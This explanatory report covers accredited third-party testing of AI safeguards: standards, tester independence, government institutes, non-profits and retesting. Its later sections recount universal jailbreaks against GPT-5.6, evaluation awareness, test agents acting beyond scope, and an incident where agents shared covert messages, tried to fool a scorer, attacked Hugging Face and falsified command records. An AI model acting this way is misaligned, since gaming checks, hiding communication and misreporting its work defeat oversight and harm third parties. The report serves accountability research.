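# Accredited third-party testing of AI safeguards: who tests, how testers stay independent, and when to retest

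## What accredited third-party testing is

In accredited third-party testing, an outside body examines a product or an organisation, and a higher body has formally recognised that tester as competent and impartial. Food, medicines, cars and aircraft all go through some form of testing, and accreditation is a common way to decide who may do it. AI systems mostly lack such a regime. Their developers build in safeguards, such as trained refusals, filters, monitoring or access limits, meant to stop misuse and harmful behaviour, and mostly judge for themselves whether the safeguards work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described its own internal testing rules in *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024), but called this type of testing "insufficient" because it rests on the decisions of single private companies.

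*ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015*, an explainer from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), sorts assessments by who does them. An organisation checking itself is the first party, a customer checking its supplier is the second, and an independent body with no stake in the outcome is the third. That last condition is harder to meet than it looks, because a tester that depends on a developer's fees has a stake in the outcome even though it is neither the developer nor a customer.

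### Test, audit, certification, accreditation

A chatbot might have a filter, a small second model that reads every request and draft answer and blocks whatever would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon.

A test examines how the system behaves. For example, a tester might write 300 requests for forbidden help, some direct and others presented as fiction or split across several messages, then send them to the system and count how many get a useful answer. AI researchers usually call this an evaluation.

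An audit examines whether an organisation's claims, controls and conduct meet stated criteria. For example, a developer's policy might require a second engineer to review each change to the filter and staff to attack the filter every quarter. The auditor would read the change log, interview the engineers and ask for the quarterly reports. Some audits also include tests.

Certification is a third party's statement that a product, person or organisation meets a standard, for example that version 4 of a filter meets standard X. Accreditation applies to the tester: the accreditation body assesses the tester and doesn't examine the filter itself. Under the International Organization for Standardization's rules for accreditation bodies (ISO, 2017), a tester may not mention its accreditation in a way that implies the accreditation body has approved a product.

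Usage varies. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use "assessment" as the umbrella word, "verification" for confirming a specific claim, and "audit" for a systematic examination that gives outsiders assurance. The audits they propose for AI companies would contain a good deal of testing. (Many of the nearly fifty co-authors work for organisations that test or audit AI, so they have an interest in the demand for it.)

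An audit can establish that a developer follows its procedure without establishing that the procedure catches people who want weapons. Suppose a second engineer reviewed every change, the quarterly test attacks took place, and the paperwork is complete. The auditor rightly passes the developer. But all the attacks were in English, and the filter lets the same requests through in Portuguese, which no audit criterion mentioned. ISO (2015), in its standard for certifying management systems, describes a certificate as assurance that an organisation has implemented a system for managing some aspect of its work. A good test result has the opposite gap. It shows what the filter did that week, but not whether a salesperson can have it switched off for a large customer without anyone's approval, which is the kind of problem an auditor finds.

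A low failure rate in a test can also be due to luck. Suppose the standard lets at most 1 percent of forbidden requests through, and one of the 300 test requests gets through, a rate of 0.33 percent. A filter with a true failure rate of exactly 1 percent would do that well or better about one time in five, and would let none of the 300 through about 5 percent of the time. Laboratories use a decision rule to determine whether a result like one failure in 300 counts as a pass. ISO's *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017) defines this as a rule for how measurement uncertainty is taken into account when someone states that a thing conforms to a requirement. Even then, the figures hold only for requests like the 300 tested, and a determined attacker will look for requests unlike them.

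### From the standard to the reader

A trustworthy test result depends on several parties. Someone writes a standard, an accreditation body checks the tester against requirements for testers, and the tester examines the developer's system. The developer gives the tester access and fixes what the tester finds. A reader, such as a customer, regulator, insurer or member of the public, then acts on the result.

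Without a shared standard, each tester sets its own pass mark, and results from different testers can't be compared. Brundage and colleagues treat meaningful safety and security standards as essential to auditing. It also matters who writes the standard. Under ISO's (2012) rules for product certifiers, the owner of a certification scheme can be a government authority, a trade association or the certifier itself. If the owner sets a weak requirement for weapons filters, the certificate will mean little even if every later step is done properly.

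Without an accreditation body, anyone can issue certificates, and readers have to judge the tester themselves. AI-specific accreditation is still new, and opinions differ on how formal the vetting of testers should be. NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements* (2024), a chapter of a report by the US government's telecommunications agency, records calls for licensing, ethical standards and peer inspection of AI auditors, along with the worry that strict credentials would further limit the already short supply of people able to do the work. The agency thought that openness about methods and goals might be the most important check on quality, with or without credentials.

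Accreditors from different countries evaluate each other against the ISO rules, so a regulator in one country can accept a certificate issued in another. Two international associations used to run this system, one for laboratories and one mainly for certifiers. According to IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations* (2026), a single body replaced both on 1 January 2026.

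Without an outside tester, the developer checks its own work. Those checks are useful because nobody knows the system better, but Brundage and colleagues point to commercial pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of a check or sign off early to meet a launch date. Anthropic expected private companies, universities and governments to serve as outside testers, with governments running a relatively small number of legally required tests, for instance on national security.

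A certification contract obliges the developer to give access to its records, equipment and staff, and to stop advertising a certificate it has lost. A tester without such a contract can only use the chatbot as any customer would.

By default, a developer can keep a test report from the public even if the report is sound and finds serious problems. Under the laboratory standard, whatever a laboratory learns while working for a customer is confidential unless the customer publishes it or agrees to its release, or the law requires disclosure. A product certifier must at least confirm, on request, whether a given certificate is valid.

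### What the international standards require

The three main standards, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission publish jointly, are ISO/IEC 17011 for accreditation bodies, ISO/IEC 17025 for testing laboratories and ISO/IEC 17065 for product certifiers. They all define impartiality as the "presence of objectivity", meaning that conflicts of interest either do not exist or are resolved so that they do not harm the work. A tester with a conflict of interest can therefore still qualify if it manages the conflict.

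ISO/IEC 17011 bars an accreditation body from testing, certifying or advising, which keeps it out of the market it supervises. Its assessors review a tester's documents and watch a sample of its work, and different people then decide whether to accredit. The decision covers a defined scope, so a laboratory accredited to test network security could not claim accreditation for testing weapons filters. Accreditation lasts at most five years, and the accreditor examines some part of the tester's work at least every two years. The accreditor can visit unannounced but ordinarily agrees the dates beforehand. Testers pay the accreditor's fees, so the accreditor also depends on money from those it judges.

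Laboratories under ISO/IEC 17025 must document the education, training and experience each job requires, authorise named people to do it, and keep monitoring them. They must also keep looking for threats to their impartiality, including those from finances and contracts, and be able to show how they remove or reduce each one. They may test at a customer's site if conditions there meet the standard, which would suit a filter that runs only on the developer's servers. ISO took the standard's definition of impartiality from an earlier standard but deleted "independence" from the list of near-synonyms. A laboratory may be a department of a larger company, so a developer's in-house test team could in principle seek accreditation. Readers therefore need to check separately whether a tester is accredited and whether it is a third party.

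The rules for product certifiers are stricter about distance. A certifier under ISO/IEC 17065 may not design, make or maintain the product it certifies, nor advise the client on it. For our filter, that rules out a firm which helps tune the filter in spring and certifies it in autumn. IAS's *ISO/IEC 17065 Sample Checklist* (2021), which a US accreditation body uses to go through the standard clause by clause, shows how the work divides up:

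- The certifier must turn down a job if it lacks the competence for any part of it.
- Whoever reviews the results and decides on the certificate must have taken no part in the evaluation.
- A panel on which no single interest predominates watches over impartiality, and may go to the authorities if the certifier's management ignores it.
- The certifier may rely on tests from the client's own laboratory, provided it manages them in a way that gives confidence in the results and keeps records to justify that confidence.

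If enforced, the first of these would be a severe constraint in AI, because few people can competently attack a weapons filter. The last leaves a lot to the certifier's judgement, so a developer could run the 300 requests itself, under supervision, and still receive a third-party certificate.

### When the developer pays

These standards do not prohibit the examined organisation from choosing and paying its examiner, an arrangement usually called "auditee pays". ISO gives paying fees as an example of what a client must do to get and keep a certificate.

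Suppose three accredited testers offer to examine the weapons filter. One is known for inventive attacks and long reports, but the developer has a launch date to meet, so it hires one of the others. Nobody lies. The hired tester tries the well-known attacks, stops when the budgeted week is over, counts a vague half-answer as a refusal, and hopes to get the contract for the next version. The reader sees only a pass from an accredited tester and can't tell how hard the tester tried.

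Accreditation bodies recognize this problem. IAS's slides on the principles of certification, *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 4* (2016), state that "A client paying for certification is a threat to impartiality." ACCREDIA (2019), Italy's accreditation body, flags certifiers with only a few clients, whose income depends on keeping every one of them. This concern applies strongly to AI, since only a handful of companies train the most capable models.

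The standards' remedies are disclosure, the oversight panel and the separate decision-maker. Each helps somewhat, but the same firm pays the decision-maker and still wants the renewal. NTIA reports commenters' warnings that formally independent auditors may not be independent in practice, because they can be captured by those who pay them. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement, so that companies cannot shop for a friendly auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They also want an urgent search for other ways to pay auditors.

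One argument for having developers pay their testers is that somebody has to pay, and the developer is the obvious candidate. NTIA also notes that demand for evaluators who are both qualified and strictly independent could exceed supply, so a strict independence rule might leave some systems with no outside check. Concern for its reputation also gives a tester a reason to be strict, but only where readers eventually find out which testers were lenient. A field experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how much reports are distorted in practice when the audited firm pays the auditor.

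### Shallow access, forewarning and change

Even an honest, well-paid tester can produce a misleading result if it has too little access. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessments of AI rely on public information and public products. A tester who sees a refusal in the chat window cannot tell whether a filter or the underlying model caused it, or whether some customers get a version with fewer guardrails. Developers who grant deeper access usually do so under individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely sees, and they can substantially influence the timing, the scope and what is made public. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels by how much the auditor has to take on trust. They put the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two, where an auditor could begin to rule out deception by the company, not yet feasible.

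Forewarning also spoils results if the developer gets hold of the 300 requests. Its engineers can then train the filter on them, which raises the score without improving protection against other requests. The usual defences are a held-out test set, made up of questions the developer never sees, and an unannounced test, where the developer does not know in advance when the test will happen or, if possible, that it will happen at all. AI testing has a further difficulty that food inspection does not. Even in an unannounced test, a model may recognise that it is probably being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result.

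A system can change after it is certified. An engineer might loosen the filter's threshold because chemistry students complain about refusals, or put a new model behind the filter, while the certificate on the website still has last month's date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one of them fails. The product standard is looser. The client must report changes that may affect its conformity, including modifications to the product, and the certifier then decides how to respond. Regular rechecks are compulsory where a certification mark stays on the product or service. Otherwise they depend on the scheme, and some schemes test a sample only once. Several laws require a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but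 each has its own definition of the term, and loosening the filter's threshold could easily be too small a change to qualify.

### Six questions for any testing arrangement

Whether a government institute, a charity or a commercial certifier does the testing, six questions bring out most of these weaknesses.

- Who chooses the tester? A developer with a free choice can choose leniency, and can drop a tester after a bad report.
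- Who pays, and does the tester's next contract depend on the developer's goodwill?
- Who approves the tester, against which written requirements, and who checks the approver?
- What may the tester see? This could be the public chat window, or it could extend to the filter's settings and logs, the model behind it and the staff who run it. It matters just as much what the developer sees of the test beforehand.
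- Who sees the result, and can the tester publish a failure without the developer's consent?
- What triggers a retest? It might be a date in the calendar, a reported change or an incident. In some arrangements nothing does.

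## Government institutes as testers: the UK AI Security Institute and the US CAISI

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test the most capable AI models with government staff and public money. AISI has been building its testing team since November 2023 and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. Neither institute charges developers, but both need their goodwill because no law in either country requires a company to hand over a model before release.

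### How the institutes get access

AISI works with AI developers by agreement. Its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* (2025) describes its testing with Anthropic and OpenAI as a voluntary collaboration, meant to inform governments about AI's risks and help the companies strengthen their systems. AISI's list of publications also includes a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a collaboration with Microsoft in May 2026 that includes safeguard testing.

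The US government was in much the same position. Ball and Frazier argued in *Kicking the Tires* (2026) that the administration had no authority to make companies submit models for vetting, but that CAISI and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, already had the tools for a voluntary scheme. CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May, the day the article appeared. The agreements cover tests before and after release and allow work in classified settings. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026), CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

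Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. These versions are useful for capability tests, which measure what a model could help someone do if every safeguard failed. To test whether the safeguards work, a tester needs the model with its filters on and, ideally, a way to see how the filters respond.

Testers have little time before a launch. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) describes three tiers of testing that the institute was working towards. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If they suggest a worrying gain in ability, staff spend one to two weeks on manual work, including some attacks by experts. Full expert attacks and studies with human participants can take several weeks, and AISI would reserve them for large jumps in capability or alarming earlier results.

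AISI also thought that testers should ideally return after significant changes to a system, such as a new tool or a longer context window. It also suggested retesting when someone outside the company discovers a new way around safeguards, since this makes a system less safe even if nobody has changed it. A retesting plan based only on fixed dates and system changes would not account for such discoveries.

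It is less clear who decides which findings become public. AISI publishes some capability results, including those for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Developers report other findings in their own documents and in their own words. NIST's announcement gives the number of evaluations but not who may publish the results or when.

Neither arrangement produces a certificate. AISI wrote in 2024 that the science was "too nascent" for outside tests to give confident assurance that a system is safe.

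### One round of testing: GPT-5.6

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, published on 9 July 2026, describes several rounds in which AISI attacked the safeguards of a new model family and OpenAI tried to repair them. AISI was looking for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that get round a model's safeguards for many different forbidden requests without a redesign for each.

AISI had grey-box access, a partial view of the system's internals that real attackers would not have. Its staff could read the exact wording of the policies, follow the reasoning of the model that decides what to block, and see immediately how the filters had labelled a message.

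AISI found universal jailbreaks for forbidden hacking requests in every round of testing up to launch, often within hours. Some let the model work through long hacking tasks by itself, and the jailbroken model appeared to keep its full skill on public hacking benchmarks. OpenAI reported that its monitors caught 94.8 percent of biological cases and 80.6 percent of cyber cases in a deliberately hard test set, which suggests that its cyber defences were weaker.

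OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak that AISI reported, and AISI then attacked the altered system. At launch, AISI still expected further testing to turn up similar jailbreaks. OpenAI nevertheless judged the safeguards sufficient and released the models, a decision AISI had no power to veto.

The card does not include the number or dates of AISI's separate testing rounds. Four private testing organisations had access from 3 June, and a limited preview for selected partners began on 26 June, so all the testing before the broad launch probably lasted weeks rather than months.

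OpenAI also ran a retest, with a much more reassuring result. An automated search, using over 700,000 hours of computing time on standard AI chips (about 80 years on a single chip), had produced a universal jailbreak. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0 percent of the tasks in a hacking benchmark called CyberGym. With the early safeguards on, it solved 10.0 percent, and after repairs it solved none. The final result covers only one known attack, and AISI kept searching for others and finding them, so a reader who saw only that result would badly overrate the system.

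Testers do not always get to retest a fix. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* (2026) reports that in the previous round, on GPT-5.5, AISI found a universal jailbreak and OpenAI updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. The law firm Burges Salmon recounts how CAISI found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in 2025 and combined them with other weaknesses into an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day. Part of that attack relied on conventional software flaws, which are usually easier to fix cleanly than a model's susceptibility to persuasion.

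### How long safeguards hold out

Safeguards improved over the period covered by AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), which includes models released up to October of that year. The UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reports that the time AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. The experts could still get round every system they tested, and protection varied between companies.

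Results from 2026 do not show a further rise in the time needed to find a jailbreak. AISI needed six hours for GPT-5.5 and often a matter of hours for GPT-5.6. These times are not directly comparable, because they also depend on the testers' skill, the kind of request and the depth of access. Deep access shortens the search, so an ordinary attacker would probably need longer. However, AISI announced in February 2026 that it had an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If such tools spread, the hours an expert needs will be a weaker measure of how safe a system is.

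Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 may have done better. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for it by 30 June, three weeks after its release, although the public had been able to use it for only about three days of that time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that its later model GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model. That score comes from the company's own test set and doesn't measure how long a new team of outside attackers would need, which would be more useful to know.

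### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its text, in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Under the framework a developer could:

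- ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies
- give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners
- choose those partners together with the government

The order provides for confidentiality and nondisclosure terms and does not require anyone to publish results. It also disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise describes the aim as more voluntary oversight, short of formal licensing. The order's section on models covers their capabilities and does not call for testing their safeguards. It does not name CAISI, though it gives NIST's director a part in the consultations.

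Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used a different power, export controls, to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released both on 9 June, with Mythos 5 a version for a small group of trusted partners that had fewer safeguards. The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the ban extended to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

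Anthropic disputed how much the bypass mattered, because in its tests weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. The company still trained a new filter, which blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

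CAISI's verdict is hard to interpret. Anthropic relayed it without saying how many attacks CAISI tried or for how long, and the 99 percent figure applies to one technique. Governments also lack a common standard for when a jailbreak is serious enough to act on, as Anthropic itself pointed out. Anthropic proposed one based on how much the jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it.

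OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6 followed a similar but less dramatic course. At the government's request, the company limited its 26 June preview to partners whose names it had shared with the government. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps together amount to licensing, despite the order's disclaimer, because every developer now knows what happened to Anthropic. The think tank regularly criticizes this administration, but its inference is reasonable, because a company that has watched a competitor withdraw its newest models three days after launch will not treat the next request as optional.

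The administration finished the framework in early August. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the administration had not disclosed the document, the testing metrics or a start date. Only participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, may see the details, according to *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* (AI Now Institute, 2026). The text was still secret on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026), and in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders still could not tell, including whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, AISI could lose early access to American models, which are most of what it tests before release. In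 November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. The White House signed a separate voluntary accord with AI companies in September, but outsiders still know little about how pre-release access works beyond the order and the companies' statements.

### What the international network agreed

Britain and the United States belong to a network of government institutes founded in November 2024. The other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network completed its first best-practice document in July 2026. The document is non-binding guidance for third-party testers.

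The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) deals with tests that a computer grades, mostly tests of capability. A tester should first write down why it is testing and exactly what it wants to measure, then choose existing question sets that measure it. Question sets that the best models already ace are no use for comparing them, and a model that has seen the questions in training may score too high. The members also agreed on how to run the test:

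- Grade every model's answers by the same criteria.
- Adjust prompts and settings to bring out a model's best performance when the aim is to find its limits, and record each adjustment and its effect.
- Compare the automatic grades with human judgements on a representative sample.

This would make capability results from different institutes easier to compare. But the document explicitly excludes safeguard testing, attacks by expert testers, and the interpretation of results. Someone hired to attack the weapons filter from the previous section would find no agreed method or pass mark in it. The network plans further guidance, particularly on agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Until the network or someone else covers safeguards, an accreditation body would have few agreed standards for judging safeguard testers.

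### Arguments for and against state testers

The main advantage of a government tester is that it can report bad results without losing a customer. OpenAI published that AISI repeatedly jailbroke GPT-5.6, which is the kind of result one would hope to see from such a tester. But this independence has limits. Anthropic, a company under test, has promised the US government staff and a "significant compute allocation" for testing. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* (2026) reports that OpenAI supplied the malicious requests AISI used to test GPT-5.5. This didn't undermine the result, because the safeguards failed on every request, but a pass on requests supplied by the developer would have been much weaker evidence.

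States also have information that private testers do not. AISI argues that a government tester can draw on national security information, for instance about who might misuse a model and how. CAISI brings in experts from other agencies and can test in classified settings. But outsiders cannot check reasoning that relies on secret information. *Gatekeeping the Frontier* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, objects that a classified threshold takes decisions about access to AI out of open politics. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* (2026) offers a sensible compromise in which the government keeps some technical detail secret but publishes which kinds of capability bring a model under the framework, what evidence counts and how the NSA director decides.

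Voluntary access is a weakness that good relations can hide for years, because a developer can decline or offer less than the tester needs. OpenAI let AISI read GPT-5.6 Sol's full reasoning but not that of the earlier models AISI compared it with, which made some of the comparisons less reliable. State testers can test open-weight models without a developer's permission, since anyone can download them, and AISI has tested two, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. They can't do this with closed models. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, adds that an access period tied to planned release misses models a company keeps for internal use. It wants companies to disclose any sufficiently capable system at any stage of development. CAISI's tests of unreleased models show that companies sometimes agree to this already, but occasional agreement is a poor basis for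 oversight.

In the American case, critics worry most about political direction. Center for American Progress points to the Defense Department's separate legal fight with Anthropic and warns that a president could hold back one company's model while letting a competitor's through. It also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The concern is mainly about the officials who act on test results. CAISI's reported verdict on Fable 5 favoured the company, but CAISI is part of the same department that imposed the export controls. Product certifiers must separate evaluation from decision, and the same rule would help here, as would published criteria and a right of appeal to a court.

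Staff are scarce throughout the field, and governments cannot match what a developer spends. Anthropic doubled the number of people working on Fable 5's safeguards in the month before launch. France's institute recommends that testers with limited resources first establish what result would change a decision, and start with light tests. The GPT-5.6 round suggests that a lack of staff matters less if testers have deep access, since AISI got past the safeguards in hours. But a shortage still limits how many models an institute can test and how often it can retest them.

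Government testers can also cause harm. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI agents in an AISI cyber test took actions against real people and organisations outside the test. AISI found 19 actions beyond the permitted scope, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, and most came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. AISI published a technical report on the incident and has since changed its security arrangements. This is more openness than the US framework has shown so far. Testers have good reasons to withhold attack details and test questions, but those reasons don't justify withholding the number of rounds, the hours spent or whether the final version passed.

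## Non-profit testers working by agreement: METR and its peers

Unlike AISI and CAISI, non-profit testers have no government backing when they ask for a model. They get access through a private contract with the developer, which determines what they see and what they may publish. The best-known non-profit tester is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which studies whether developers are likely to lose control of their AI agents. Its peers include Transluce, a research lab in San Francisco, and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks.

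METR is funded mainly by donations. It accepts no money from AI companies and no gifts from employees of frontier developers, but developers give it a significant amount of free computing. AISI is among its donors, and the European AI Office pays it for technical assistance. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR explained that it had not meant to claim that it was auditing anyone or providing "meaningful oversight".

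### The terms OpenAI has disclosed

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes from several of the company's contracts with outside testers. Testers sign a nondisclosure agreement. One quoted clause lets them publish research based on their work if the use is not commercial, they reveal no confidential information without written permission, and OpenAI has approved the text in writing. OpenAI describes its review as a check on confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause doesn't limit the company's grounds for refusing approval.

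The broad definition of confidential information covers any model still unreleased when the tester wants to publish, everything that model produced, and anything the tester created by using it. Another excerpt also includes the terms of the agreement. If a tester found something so alarming that OpenAI shelved the model, the tester would need OpenAI's permission to tell anyone, perhaps for years.

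Another excerpt is more generous. It lets researchers publish non-commercial work on the generally available version of a model without approval, and it ends most secrecy duties after two years, except for trade secrets. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative and doesn't indicate which testers get which terms. The permission to publish without approval covers only the public version, which lacks the deeper access that makes a private test worth doing. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave some testers early versions, versions with fewer safeguards, or the model's written reasoning. By default it offers only models intended for the public, and it decides when a test needs more.

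OpenAI offers all its outside testers compensation, either money or free use of its models, and some decline it. The compensation never depends on the results. This removes the most obvious incentive to please OpenAI, but a tester who wants to work on the next model still needs OpenAI to invite it back.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for placing evaluators inside AI companies, recommends that such agreements cover access rights, security, the evaluator's independence and legal protection. The excerpts OpenAI released cover secrecy and publication but don't promise access or protection from legal action. People who test without any agreement are even worse off. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reviewed the policies of seven major AI companies and found that researchers acting in good faith risked losing their accounts.

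### What developers use outside testers for

Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from an industry body of frontier developers, gives outside assessment three possible purposes.

The first is confirmation, in which an outsider checks the developer's own work. The outsider might rerun the developer's 300 requests against the weapons filter and check whether the same number fail. This requires a nearly identical version of the system and full records of the original test. Or the outsider might review only the documents and judge whether the test measures what it should and whether the results justify the launch. A document review is cheaper but can't catch mistakes made while running the test. OpenAI used a document review for gpt-oss, an open-weight model. It had trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible, and few outsiders could afford to repeat that experiment, so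 it asked outsiders to criticise the method. It then recorded which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

In robustness testing, outsiders use their own methods, including attacks. For the weapons filter, they would write new requests. They need the system with its real safeguards on and, ideally, a list of known weaknesses so that they don't spend time rediscovering them. AISI's jailbreaking of GPT-5.6 is an example. This kind of work is the most useful for a reader who distrusts the developer, because a flaw in the developer's test doesn't carry over into the outsider's.

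Supplementation means adding expertise or staff to the developer's own testing. For example, a virologist might help write the questions. This help is valuable, but the virologist is then not an independent check on the test. Readers who see a respected tester's name in a launch document should therefore look for what the tester did.

The Forum regards all three as additions to internal testing, not replacements, and wants testers to receive only the minimum information necessary. That is sensible for security, but *Embedded Assessments* points out that it may be hard to foresee every kind of access an evaluator will need. METR ran into this difficulty in its largest investigation of 2026.

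### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an AI agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are unintentionally impossible. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but some found a way to leave each other messages in a shared software store and used it to look for ways to fool the automatic scorer. On 11 July hundreds of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly to learn how the scorer worked.

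METR publicly called for independent investigations of such incidents, The Decoder reported in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. On 29 July, METR agreed terms with OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company also brought in the security firm CrowdStrike and used METR's work in its own analysis.

#### Scope and access

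METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the arrangement in detail. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices on seven agreed questions. Six were close to questions METR had proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour. The question was fair, but its answer could take some of the blame off the models.

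OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July. That excluded the improvised message boards agents had been using in training since May, as well as the breach of OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July. The parties also agreed not to cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether its planned repairs would work, so the best-documented outside investigation of an AI incident provides little information about safeguards.

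OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts of agents at work, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR wrote in its drafts that its access had gaps, and OpenAI invited the team back twice, extending the work from two planned days to six. By the end, the team had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the main message board. It also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. It could not search OpenAI's systems itself or question the main model involved, an internal prototype that OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted.

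To check whether the transcripts were complete, METR picked 100 messages from the board at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its collection were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. The check relied on OpenAI's copy of the board, and agents sometimes communicated elsewhere, but it is much better evidence than a developer's assurance.

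#### What METR found

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the agents ran on the internal prototype and 5 percent on GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents often recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. METR found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained falsified records, in which the recorded command was not the one the agent had run. All the cases METR found were small trials, though it could not rule out subtler ones.

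The benchmark contributed because agents with impossible tasks had a strong reason to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI now scrutinizes agents' written reasoning, tool use and actions more closely, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

#### The $400,000 and the AI analyst

METR took no payment for the investigation, but it accepted free credits for OpenAI's models and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (word fragments), too much for three people to read in six days. OpenAI also raised the team's limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

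Credits don't pay salaries, so they are a weaker inducement than a fee, but they give the developer control over whether the work can continue. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, count a tester that relies on a provider's credits as only partly in control of its resources, whereas a tester with a charitable grant has control for as long as the grant lasts.

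METR used the credits to run teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which read the transcripts and picked out passages for humans to inspect. Sol was one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The Sol agents made mistakes that METR's team missed for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. When one of those agents submitted malicious code to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless description, Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

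METR could not rule out that Sol had lied in its analysis. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) summed up the problem: "the tool, the subject and the funder were the same company." It also reported that Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood member of the team, called the work a "slop-vestigation" because AI had done so much of the reading. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge objected that flawed tools were making up for far too little human time.

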